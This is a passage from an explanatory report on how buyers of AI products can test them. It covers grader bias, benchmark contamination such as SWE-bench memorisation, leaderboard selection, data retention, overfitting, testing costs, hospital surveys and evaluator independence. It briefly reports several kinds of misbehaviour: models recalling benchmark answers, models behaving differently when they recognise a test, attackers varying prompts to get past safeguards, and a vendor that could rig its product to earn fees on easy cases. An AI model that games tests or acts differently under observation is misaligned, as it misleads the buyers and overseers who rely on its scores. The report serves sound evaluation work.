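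The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often with every model. Lee and colleagues show that a buyer can check the grader once and reuse the result if this holds. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where it doesn't. On biology questions, a Gemma model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model. One grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. The grader was much worse at spotting Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's. The insurer therefore needs human grades for both Larch's and Rowan's summaries to compare them.

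### Combining machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the machine's grades for a rough estimate and a small human sample to correct it. Suppose the handlers grade 200 randomly chosen summaries by the new model and accept 69% of them. The grader accepts 80% of the same 200, so it is 11 points too generous. On another 5,000 summaries by the same model, it accepts 78%. The estimate is

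78% + (69% − 80%) = 67%

The human grades remove the grader's bias, whatever its size, and the 5,000 machine grades reduce the effect of chance in choosing the 200. If the grader and handlers disagree on 30 of the 200, the margin is about 5.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the human grades alone. The insurer can reduce the margin slightly by giving the machine grades less weight, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. With the best weight, the margin is about 5 points, which would take about 330 human grades without the machine grades.

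Lee and colleagues object that this method gives wrong results if the human-graded cases have a different share of good answers from the rest. This affects a company that reuses old labels, but not a buyer that draws a fresh random sample from each candidate's summaries. Fiedler found the weighted version the most reliable of the methods compared, though on the biology questions it put Gemma about 14 points ahead instead of 4.8. When a machine grader is that poor, the insurer should have people grade more of the summaries. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs. If the machine's grades are uninformative, that number is the same as without the machine.

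## How do contamination and overfitting distort public and private tests?

Contamination and overfitting both raise a test score without making the model better at the work. Contamination means the model has had access to some of the test's questions or answers. Overfitting means tuning or choosing a system to fit one test, so that its score there overstates its performance elsewhere. Public benchmarks are exposed to both. A private test set, which the buyer keeps from the vendor and the public, is much less likely to be contaminated, but the buyer can easily overfit to it by using the same cases repeatedly.

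Repeating a vendor's benchmark doesn't reveal contamination or overfitting. If Larch had seen the benchmark's answers in training, its scores would be too high for its vendor (R), for outside testers (B) and through the insurer's own endpoint (S). The inflation would show up only in S − T, the difference between Larch's benchmark score and its score on letters it had never seen.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

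The 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. But the original fixes and the projects' release notes are public, and many companies train their models on such material.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorized. GPT-5 received each problem with its correct fix and had 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized, changing its approach as it went. A separate model rated how much the tested model revealed. In the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed the answer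 itself.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini recited details of the description and the fix when given only a problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but a model that remembers a fix may also be able to solve the problem without it. The benchmark's faulty problems give better evidence that memory affected scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

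GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for. The model's reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination could have added less than that, because GPT-5.2 could have guessed some of the missing details, or more, because memory may also have helped it with sound problems. OpenAI gives no estimate of the total.

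Using public material doesn't always lead to this much contamination. When OpenAI ran the same check on SWE-bench Pro, it found far fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the advice because many of the tasks appeared to be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that this affects about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. The best score had reached 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

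### Comparing old questions with new ones

A tester can estimate how many points contamination adds by writing new questions of the same kind and measuring how far the score drops. But the score may also drop because the new questions are harder. ARC Prize has this problem with its own benchmarks, which have public puzzles and "semi-private" ones that only the companies it tests can see. In ARC-AGI-1, its first set of grid puzzles, the public ones are easier, so ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 10 points between the two scores. In ARC-AGI-2, the two sets are closely matched and the limit is 3 points. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the semi-private ones, and the limit is 15 points.

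A tester can correct for difficulty by giving both sets to someone who can't have memorised the old questions. Suppose the insurer's handlers write 1,000 new documents in the style of the public benchmark, and colleagues who had no part in writing them sort both sets:

| Sorted correctly | Published documents | New documents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers | 84% | 82% | 2 points |
| Larch | 86% | 79% | 7 points |

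The handlers' drop suggests the new documents are about 2 points harder. The other 5 points of Larch's drop could come from contamination or from tuning to the benchmark. But even with 1,000 documents in each set, chance could produce a difference of 4 or 5 points. This comparison takes a lot of work and gives a doubtful answer, so most buyers should leave it to the organisations that run benchmarks and spend their time on their own letters.

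An easier approach is to use material that is newer than the model. A letter that arrived last week can't be in the training data of a model released in the summer. This works only for a while with a public benchmark, because each new model has later training data. It also fails if the model can look up the answers on the web during the test, as in Liu and Han's early runs. ARC Prize leaves web search off partly because a model's searches could leak private puzzles to the web.

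Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a simple model to explain why public tests lose value over time. They measure how well a question separates good models from better ones as

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is highest when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers can fully predict. A question of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.8 has a fifth of its original power. Exposure can do more harm than this formula implies, because a question that only one vendor's model has seen favours that model, even if a rival's is better. The formula treats the question as merely less informative, although Esposito and Zhang allow for such bias elsewhere in their model.

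They recommend publishing how a benchmark works while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. A buyer can do the same by giving vendors its scoring guide and pass rule but not its test letters.

### Models tuned to a type of test

Secret questions don't help much if they closely resemble public ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that the first two ARC benchmarks have this problem. The puzzles reach the model as grids of numbers, and the test prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. It must have learned the code in training. It need not have seen any private puzzles, since practice on the public ones would help with both sets. Chollet and colleagues can't say how large the effect is, or whether developers intended it.

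Claude Opus 5's more recent result is harder to judge. In July 2026, it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained Opus 5 on similar games without seeing the private ones. Anthropic had not explained the gain.

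Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor Opus 4.8 there too, but by much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game is weak evidence, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall.

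Opus 5 probably became better at unfamiliar puzzles in general, and improved even more on the kind in ARC-AGI-3. The distinction matters less for that benchmark now because its scores can no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five models with more than 97% on it by November.

This kind of tuning misleads a buyer who takes a benchmark score as a sign of general ability, but it does much less harm in the buyer's own test. ARC's designers want to know how a model copes with something new, whereas the insurer wants to know how it will handle next month's letters. If the vendor tunes Rowan to insurance letters, the insurer gets a better product. The score would mislead the insurer only if the vendor had tuned Rowan to the particular letters in the test.

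### Publishing only the best result

A vendor can also inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the lower-rated one.

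The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site. Choosing the highest-scoring version improved their result even when the versions were nearly identical, and even when they were exactly identical and their scores could differ only by luck.

A company can reasonably build ten versions of a model and release the best, but the winner's published score includes the luck that helped it win, and nobody outside the company sees the other nine. The site could have removed most of that luck by basing the published score only on votes cast after the company had chosen. The study is from April 2025 and doesn't show how the site works today, but a buyer can ask any vendor how many versions it tested before it published a score.

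### What happens to private cases after the buyer sends them

The insurer's letters have never been on the web, so Larch and Rowan almost certainly weren't trained on them before the first test. But to test a closed model, the insurer must send the letters to an endpoint that someone else operates.

ARC Prize requires vendors to agree not to keep its puzzles, but calls them semi-private because some leakage is still possible. In June 2026, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to accept 30 days' storage of prompts and answers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. It now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't state when it ran those tests or on what terms.

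Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a safety reason for the rule, which is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see some of them, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

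Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI had previewed something similar in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The main terms for business customers in late 2026 come from Anthropic's *Covered Models* and OpenAI's guide for developers:

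| | Anthropic's Fable models | OpenAI's endpoints for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual storage | At least 30 days | Up to 30 days for misuse monitoring |
| Zero retention | Temporary option for eligible customers | For customers OpenAI approves |
| Training on the data | Only with explicit permission | Only if the customer opts in |
| Main exceptions | Safety investigations and legal duties | Legal duties, suspected child abuse images, some features |

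A tester could easily overlook the last exception. OpenAI's tools for running evaluations, uploading files and sending requests in batches all keep data until the customer deletes it, and none qualifies for zero retention. An insurer with zero retention could therefore keep OpenAI from storing its letters by sending them one at a time from its own computers, but OpenAI would store a copy if the insurer used the evaluation tool.

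A vendor that stores a letter for 30 days also can't train a model on it unless the customer opts in or the vendor breaks its own terms. ARC Prize has more reason to worry than most buyers, because its scores influence the whole industry's reputation and a vendor could gain a lot from seeing the puzzles, whereas it has little to gain from training on one insurer's letters. A national health service about to sign a contract for hundreds of hospitals should be more careful than the insurer. Every buyer still has to protect its customers' or patients' personal data, whatever the risk to the test.

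An ordinary request gives the vendor the letter but not the correct team, so the answer key is easier to protect than the letters. But the insurer could give the key away by uploading a spreadsheet with both to a vendor's dashboard. A model that grades summaries against reference answers also receives both, which is another reason to choose a grader from a company that isn't competing for the contract. If the insurer buys a finished product built on another company's model, it should ask both companies what data they keep.

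### Secure test environments

The buyer can avoid sending test cases to the vendor by running the model on machines it controls. If the model is open-weight, the buyer mainly needs the hardware to run it. If the model is closed, the vendor has to agree to install its software in an environment with no outside connection.

ARC Prize does something like this for open-source entries to its benchmarks. It reads the entrant's code to check that it doesn't record sensitive data or contact unknown services, then swaps in the private puzzles and runs the program itself. Entrants must hand over everything needed to run their system, which the sellers of leading closed models are unlikely to do. The private puzzles can still leak, because most competitive entries send their heavy computing to an outside company. The foundation keeps another, more private set of puzzles for its competition.

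A sealed environment can also change what the buyer is testing. If the live product looks up vehicle records on the internet, an offline version might send more letters to the wrong team. The insurer could put a copy of those records inside the environment. Otherwise, it could test through the ordinary endpoint on the strictest data terms it can get, and treat the test letters as exposed from then on.

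### How a buyer overfits to its own test

During a pilot, a vendor sees many of the buyer's cases and hears which ones went wrong. It will adjust its product in response, as it should. If Rowan's vendor learns that letters from one garage belong with the fraud team, the fix will help with future letters from that garage. But if the insurer then scores the new version on the same pilot letters, the score will also rise because of fixes that help with only one letter. The insurer can avoid counting those fixes by scoring the new version on letters that arrived after the vendor finished its changes.

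The buyer's own staff can overfit even if the vendor never sees a result. Suppose an engineer at the insurer writes 20 prompts for Rowan, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each one on a different set of 200 letters. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winning prompt will appear to be about 85% accurate. In daily use it will be right 80% of the time, like the other 19.

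The engineer would more likely test all the prompts on the same 200 letters. This shrinks the effect, because an easy or hard set of letters moves all 20 scores together and only the differences between prompts can help one of them win. If d is the share of letters that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong, the winner's advantage is about

1.87 × √(d / 2n)

With d at 8% and n at 200, that is 2.6 points. The advantage grows with the number of prompts, but more and more slowly:

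| Equally good prompts tried | Advantage with separate letters | Advantage with shared letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

(Sharing the letters doesn't remove the risk that the whole set is unusually easy. All the scores would then be too high, whichever prompt won.)

Real prompts differ in quality, so the engineer should still choose the one with the highest score, but she shouldn't report that score as the accuracy the insurer can expect. The same applies to choosing among models, effort settings or versions of a harness. A few points of luck can easily decide a purchase. A model that is right 74% of the time, below the insurer's 76% minimum for a pilot, could appear to meet that minimum after the engineer tries 20 prompts.

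### Protecting the final test

The simplest remedy is to set aside a final set of letters that nobody uses until all the choices are made. The engineer can try as many prompts as she likes on the practice letters. She then runs the highest-scoring prompt once on the final set and uses that score as the result. On average, it will equal the true 80%, because the final letters weren't used to choose the prompt.

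This works only once. If the product fails and its vendor asks for another try, the insurer needs new letters, and even then repeated tries make a false acceptance more likely. With a pass mark of 783 out of 1,000, a model whose true rate is 76% has a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor's changes between tries leave that rate the same, the model's chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The insurer should therefore set the number of tries, along with the pass mark, before the first one. If it allows three, raising the mark to 790 for each brings the overall chance back below 5%.

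#### Limiting what each attempt reveals

When new cases are hard to get, as with a rare disease, a buyer may have to reuse the same ones many times. It then needs to limit what people learn from each attempt, because even a total score reveals more than one might expect.

Suppose a test requires products to mark each of 1,000 letters as urgent or not, and half of them are urgent. A program submits 400 sets of random guesses and receives only the total score for each set. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 400 sets on each letter. Its final answers will be about 69% right on those letters, but still only 50% right on any others. No sensible buyer would allow a vendor 400 attempts, but the buyer's own engineers could make dozens in a week.

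The Ladder, a method designed for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the best one so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. The random guesser would learn almost nothing, because its totals rarely differ by enough. The insurer could use a margin of 3 points and round the scores it announces to the nearest whole point.

The reusable holdout uses a visible practice set and a hidden one. To check a prompt, someone sends it to a program that holds both sets. If the two scores are close, the program returns the practice score, which reveals very little about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, the prompt has probably overfitted to the practice cases, and the program returns the hidden score with a little random noise. These replies reveal more, so the owner has to replace the hidden set after a fixed number of them.

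Both methods allow more, but not unlimited, attempts on the same cases, and they work best with large test sets. On a set of 200 cases, the noise and margins would hide most of the improvements the buyer wants to find. A simpler option for the insurer is to tell vendors only whether they passed the final test, and to discuss individual mistakes on the practice letters. If it has to show a vendor a letter from the final test to settle a dispute, it should retire that letter.

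#### Fresh cases

New letters are the best protection, and the insurer receives 2,000 a day. The 300 letters that it runs through Rowan every week have gone to the vendor's endpoint many times, and its engineers have probably looked at the failures while improving the prompt. Those letters are still useful for noticing sudden changes, but the insurer shouldn't use them to decide whether to accept a new version. It can draw new ones from recent post and move the old final set to the practice pile.

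If several insurers share a test, or one publishes its method, the test files need protection too. OpenAI suggests putting benchmark files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. The string only helps if developers filter for it.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so test cases should resemble real use as closely as possible. The insurer should send its test letters through the same software as its ordinary post, without labels such as "test case 14".

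## What does testing cost, and who pays for it?

An acceptance test can cost a buyer from a couple of thousand dollars to tens of thousands, and much of that usually goes to the people who judge the answers. The expense makes sense when a bad purchase would cost far more. Small buyers would often lose less from a bad product than they would spend on the test, so they have good reason to rely on the vendor's figures or on someone else's test.

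### A budget for one test

Suppose a US hospital is considering a tool that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's regular doctor what happened in the hospital. It runs the tool on 600 past cases, and two nurses spend ten minutes each checking every draft. The checking takes 200 hours. At $90 an hour, that costs $18,000, or $30 a case, excluding computing costs.

The cost depends heavily on what people have to check. If the insurer pays two handlers £25 an hour and each spends two minutes on each of 1,000 letters, the answer key costs about £1,700. A program can then grade any number of models against that key for almost nothing. The hospital can't reuse an answer key this way, because each tool writes different summaries and the nurses have to read them all. Testing three tools would cost $54,000. If the second nurse checked only one case in five, the cost per tool would fall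 from $18,000 to $10,800. That saving is sensible as long as the two nurses mostly agree on the cases they both check.

Computing costs little for short tasks, but agents can be expensive to test. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues report that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of under $2 a run. Running one leading model once through the whole of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 before caching (reusing text the model has already processed). Testing GPT-6 Astra at one effort level cost ARC Prize almost $50,000.

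*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, daily.dev's summary of the same article, says that repeating the runs enough times for a credible result raises the cost at least eightfold, which would take the GAIA figure above $22,000. Testers can shrink plain question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Even the larger saving is of limited use to a buyer with a pass mark, because a test long enough to rank models may be much too short to show whether one of them is right 76% of the time.

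Running an expensive model can cost as much as paying the reviewers. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting. At that price, running 600 tasks once each would cost about $15,900.

### When a test pays for itself

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool is bad. A bad tool would cost it $200,000 in fees, wasted time and corrections, and a good one would be worth $100,000. The test catches 90% of bad tools and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the hospital would otherwise buy the tool untested, the test gains it

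(0.3 × 0.9 × $200,000) − (0.7 × 0.1 × $100,000) − $18,000 = $29,000

The first term is the $54,000 loss that the hospital avoids, on average, by catching a bad tool. The second is the $7,000 it gives up, on average, by rejecting a good one.

The 30% is a guess, though not a wild one. About a quarter of the radiology algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed did substantially worse on outside data. The hospital can also see how much the guess matters by trying other values:

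| Chance that the tool is bad | Buy without testing | Test first | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $85,000 | $66,500 | $0 |
| 30% | $10,000 | $39,000 | $0 |
| 50% | −$50,000 | $17,000 | $0 |
| 70% | −$110,000 | −$5,000 | $0 |

Testing is the best choice if the chance of a bad tool is between about 15% and 65%. Above that range, the hospital should look for another product. At 5%, even a free test would leave the hospital $500 worse off on average, because the test would reject a good tool more often than it would catch a bad one. Testing can therefore leave a buyer worse off if it already has strong evidence for a product.

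A small clinic faces the same odds but has less money at stake. Suppose a bad tool would cost it $30,000 and a good one would be worth $15,000. On average, testing would save the clinic $8,100 by catching bad tools and lose it $1,050 by rejecting good ones, for a net benefit of $7,050. Because the test costs $18,000, the clinic would lose about $11,000 by testing.

A shorter test hardly helps. Checking 50 cases would cost only $1,500, but a test that is 90% reliable with 600 cases would, with 50, catch only about 64% of bad tools and wrongly reject about 36% of good ones. The clinic would gain roughly $560 from this test. It would do nearly as well to try the tool for an afternoon and accept the remaining risk, since the trial should expose a tool that plainly doesn't work.

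This calculation counts only the buyer's money. If a summary leaves out a drug allergy, the patient bears most of the harm, so skipping the test can be rational for the clinic but bad for its patients.

### How many hospitals test

US hospitals provide the best survey data on how many buyers test. The American Hospital Association asks them what share of their predictive models has been evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. MedTech Dive reported that in 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients.

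Two sets of figures are in circulation for 2024. In one, 82% of hospitals checked accuracy and 74% checked bias. In the other, from Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the rates were 70.7% and 56.9%. Both use the same survey but count different things, as is clear from Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, who give both counts:

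| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked accuracy of at least a few | 80% | 82% |
| Checked bias in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Checked bias in at least a few | 73% | 74% |

The lower count better shows whether hospitals test what they buy. The 61% for 2023 was almost certainly counted the same way. By that count, testing became clearly more common in a year, while the higher count barely changed.

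*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024, 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models checked accuracy, checked bias and monitored performance after installation for most or all of their models. Another 32.6% did none of these for most of their models.

These figures probably overstate acceptance testing. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not reply. The question also doesn't cover whether the hospital tested the model before paying for it, or whether a bad result could have stopped the purchase.

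#### Which hospitals test

A hospital that belongs to a group is much more likely to test than one that stands alone. Chang and colleagues give these rates for all or most models:

| | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
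| Urban | 65% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

The gap in testing for accuracy is 9 points between the smallest and largest hospitals, and 35 points between independent hospitals and system members. The small fall among independent hospitals could be chance, since fewer than 200 of those in the 2024 survey used predictive models. But they clearly did not share in the improvement, probably because a system can test a model once for all its hospitals, while an independent hospital has to pay for the whole test itself.

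Money also affects who buys AI. Everson and colleagues found that 74% of the hospitals with the highest operating margins used generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year, compared with 52% of the rest. Among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI.

Adoption has since jumped. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, and 77% used generative AI. Counting only tools built into the health-record system, use of generative AI roughly doubled, from about 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. For predictive AI, the paper gives 69% in a table and 66% in its text. The 69% fits the other figures better, because 66% of hospitals used both kinds.

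The most common use of generative AI, at 73% of hospitals, was writing notes from recordings of appointments. Someone has to read these notes to check them, so testing them is more like the $18,000 example than the insurer's test against an answer key.

### Why buyers test too little

A vendor usually knows more about its product's weaknesses than any buyer, because it has heard other customers' complaints and knows how many versions it tried before publishing a score. A buyer who can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one won't pay the careful one more, so vendors have less reason to be careful. Testing would help, but buyers mostly test separately and don't share the results.

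Suppose 50 small clinics are considering the same tool. If each ran the 600-case test, together they would spend $900,000 to learn much the same thing. One shared test would cost $18,000 and be worth $7,050 to each clinic, or $352,500 to all 50, if the result holds for all of them. But no clinic would pay $18,000 for a test worth $7,050 to it. If one did pay and published the result, the other 49 could use it for free, which makes the published result what economists call a public good.

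Esposito and Zhang make the same argument about benchmarks in a formal model. An organisation that pays for a test captures only a share α of the value the test creates for everyone. It stops spending when

α × (value to everyone of one more dollar of testing) = $1

If each clinic captures a fiftieth of the benefit, it stops spending on tests when another dollar would still be worth $50 to the group. The model leaves out organisations that test for other reasons, such as a university that wants publications or a newsletter that wants readers. Their tests help buyers, but buyers can't count on them continuing. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, has paused adding new models.

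Esposito and Zhang also expect good benchmarks to become more expensive, because few experts can write questions that the best models still get wrong. Their evidence on what such experts cost comes from micro1, a data-labelling firm that would gain from higher spending on this work. The problem is less serious for buyers, who can test models on everyday work. A hospital's test needs ordinary patients rather than questions at the limits of human knowledge, and its nurses already know how to judge a discharge summary.

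A buyer may also have reasons not to share its results. Publishing a bad result from an $18,000 test would save the buyer's competitors from making the same mistake, and some contracts forbid publication.

### Vendors that pay outside testers

In some ways it makes sense for vendors to pay for testing. A vendor can have its product tested once, show every buyer the result and recover the cost through the price. If 50 clinics share the cost of an $18,000 test, each pays $360. The vendor can also fix any problems the tester finds before it sells the product. But the vendor wants a good result, and a tester that hopes to be hired again has a reason to provide one.

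The largest such arrangement so far tests the safety of advanced models, not their usefulness to buyers. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture, a consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, look for dangerous behaviour and test its safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company says that money from a shared pool or the government would be better (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Neither exists yet. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code.

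An open letter published the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for more distance between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Its signatories, who include the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, say an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. They also want funding to continue after an unflattering report. Accenture's use of Claude Code seems hard to reconcile with the condition on other significant business.

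*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's member organisations depend on a small group of funders with ties to the AI industry, and that staff move between evaluators and AI companies. The head of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's detailed independence rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a company from using future access to its models as leverage.

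None of this shows that any evaluator has softened a result. But the concern about future access is strong, because an evaluator can disclose every past payment and still worry about not being invited back next year. A multi-year contract that the vendor can't cancel over bad findings would help more than disclosure.

A buyer who receives a vendor-funded report should ask who chose the tester and the test cases. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor could have kept the report private, since the vendor may have commissioned several reports and released only the most favorable one.

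### Shared and public testing

Buyers can avoid the vendor's influence by paying for a test together. The 50 clinics could each contribute $360 and share the results only with members, so others would have to join to see them. Hospital systems already do something similar internally.

Members of a pool can have conflicts of interest too. A hospital that bought the tool last year may not want to hear that it is bad, and a large member may choose cases that resemble its own patients. The pool can reduce both problems by drawing cases at random from every member and agreeing on the pass rule before anyone sees a result.

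A government can pay for tests that no group of buyers would organise. New York is setting up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test advanced AI systems and train safety experts. Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that the centre started with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. According to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026), Binghamton University will host the centre, which will use computers from Empire AI, a state programme.

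Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, says the centre aims to check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it. This would help every buyer, but only with some questions. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) says researchers will examine whether systems are secure, and whether people can manipulate them or get dangerous results from them. The donation would pay for more than 1,600 tests like the hospital's, but the centre's announced plans do not include checking discharge summaries. Because private donors provided the first money, the state should say whether any of them has a stake in a company whose models the centre tests.

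*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would collect fees from AI companies, accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Vendors would then pay for testing without choosing their testers. The federation prefers this to direct testing by federal agencies, partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions will make those agencies less independent.

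Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan, because an auditor would have much less reason to please a vendor that can't choose it next time. The plan's weakness is that the fees are voluntary. A vendor with a poor product could stay out, and one that disliked its results could leave and stop paying. Large buyers could discourage this by refusing products that have not been through the clearinghouse.

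The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, if a clearinghouse checked only whether every vendor had filled in the right forms, its certificate would reassure buyers but give them very little information about the models.

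### Insurance and payment by result

Insurance could also cover the loss if the product performs badly. The insurer would then want its own evidence about the product.

Suppose the hospital wants cover for the $200,000 it would lose on a bad tool. With a 30% chance of that loss, an underwriter would need at least $60,000 to break even, which is more than the hospital would sensibly pay. If the underwriter first runs the $18,000 test and the tool passes, the chance that it is bad falls to

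(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 4.5%

The break-even price falls to about $9,100, plus a share of the test's cost. If the underwriter covers 50 hospitals that use the same tool, that share is small.

An underwriter that tests badly loses its own money, so it has a better reason to be accurate than a tester paid a fixed fee. But it can protect itself with exclusions instead of tests. A policy that pays only if the tool stops working altogether is no evidence of the summaries' quality. An underwriter that hopes to insure all of a vendor's customers may also go easy on that vendor. A fully insured hospital has less reason to watch for mistakes, so the policy should make it bear part of any loss.

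Under payment by result, the vendor bears part of the risk. Suppose Rowan's vendor charges the insurer only for letters that reach the right team. The insurer would mostly be paying for letters that its handlers would have sorted correctly anyway. Paying for the improvement would make more sense. If handlers sort 86% of letters correctly with Rowan and 80% without it, the vendor earns a fee on 6% of the 2,000 letters that arrive each day, or 120 letters.

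Measuring that improvement is expensive. If the insurer keeps hiding Rowan's suggestion on 5% of letters, it can compare 2,000 unaided letters a month with 2,000 aided ones. The margin of error on the 6-point difference would still be about 2.3 points, so chance alone could change a month's bill by more than a third. Grading all 4,000 letters as carefully as the answer key would cost about £6,700 a month. Settling the bill yearly would reduce the effect of chance, so the insurer could grade fewer letters each month.

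The two sides would also disagree about borderline letters, because the insurer pays the vendor for every letter counted as correct. If the contract allows it, the vendor might program Rowan to make suggestions only on easy letters. Payment by result therefore works best where ordinary records already show whether the job succeeded and the vendor can't choose its cases. Testing is still needed, but it is spread over the life of the contract.

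### What only the buyer can test

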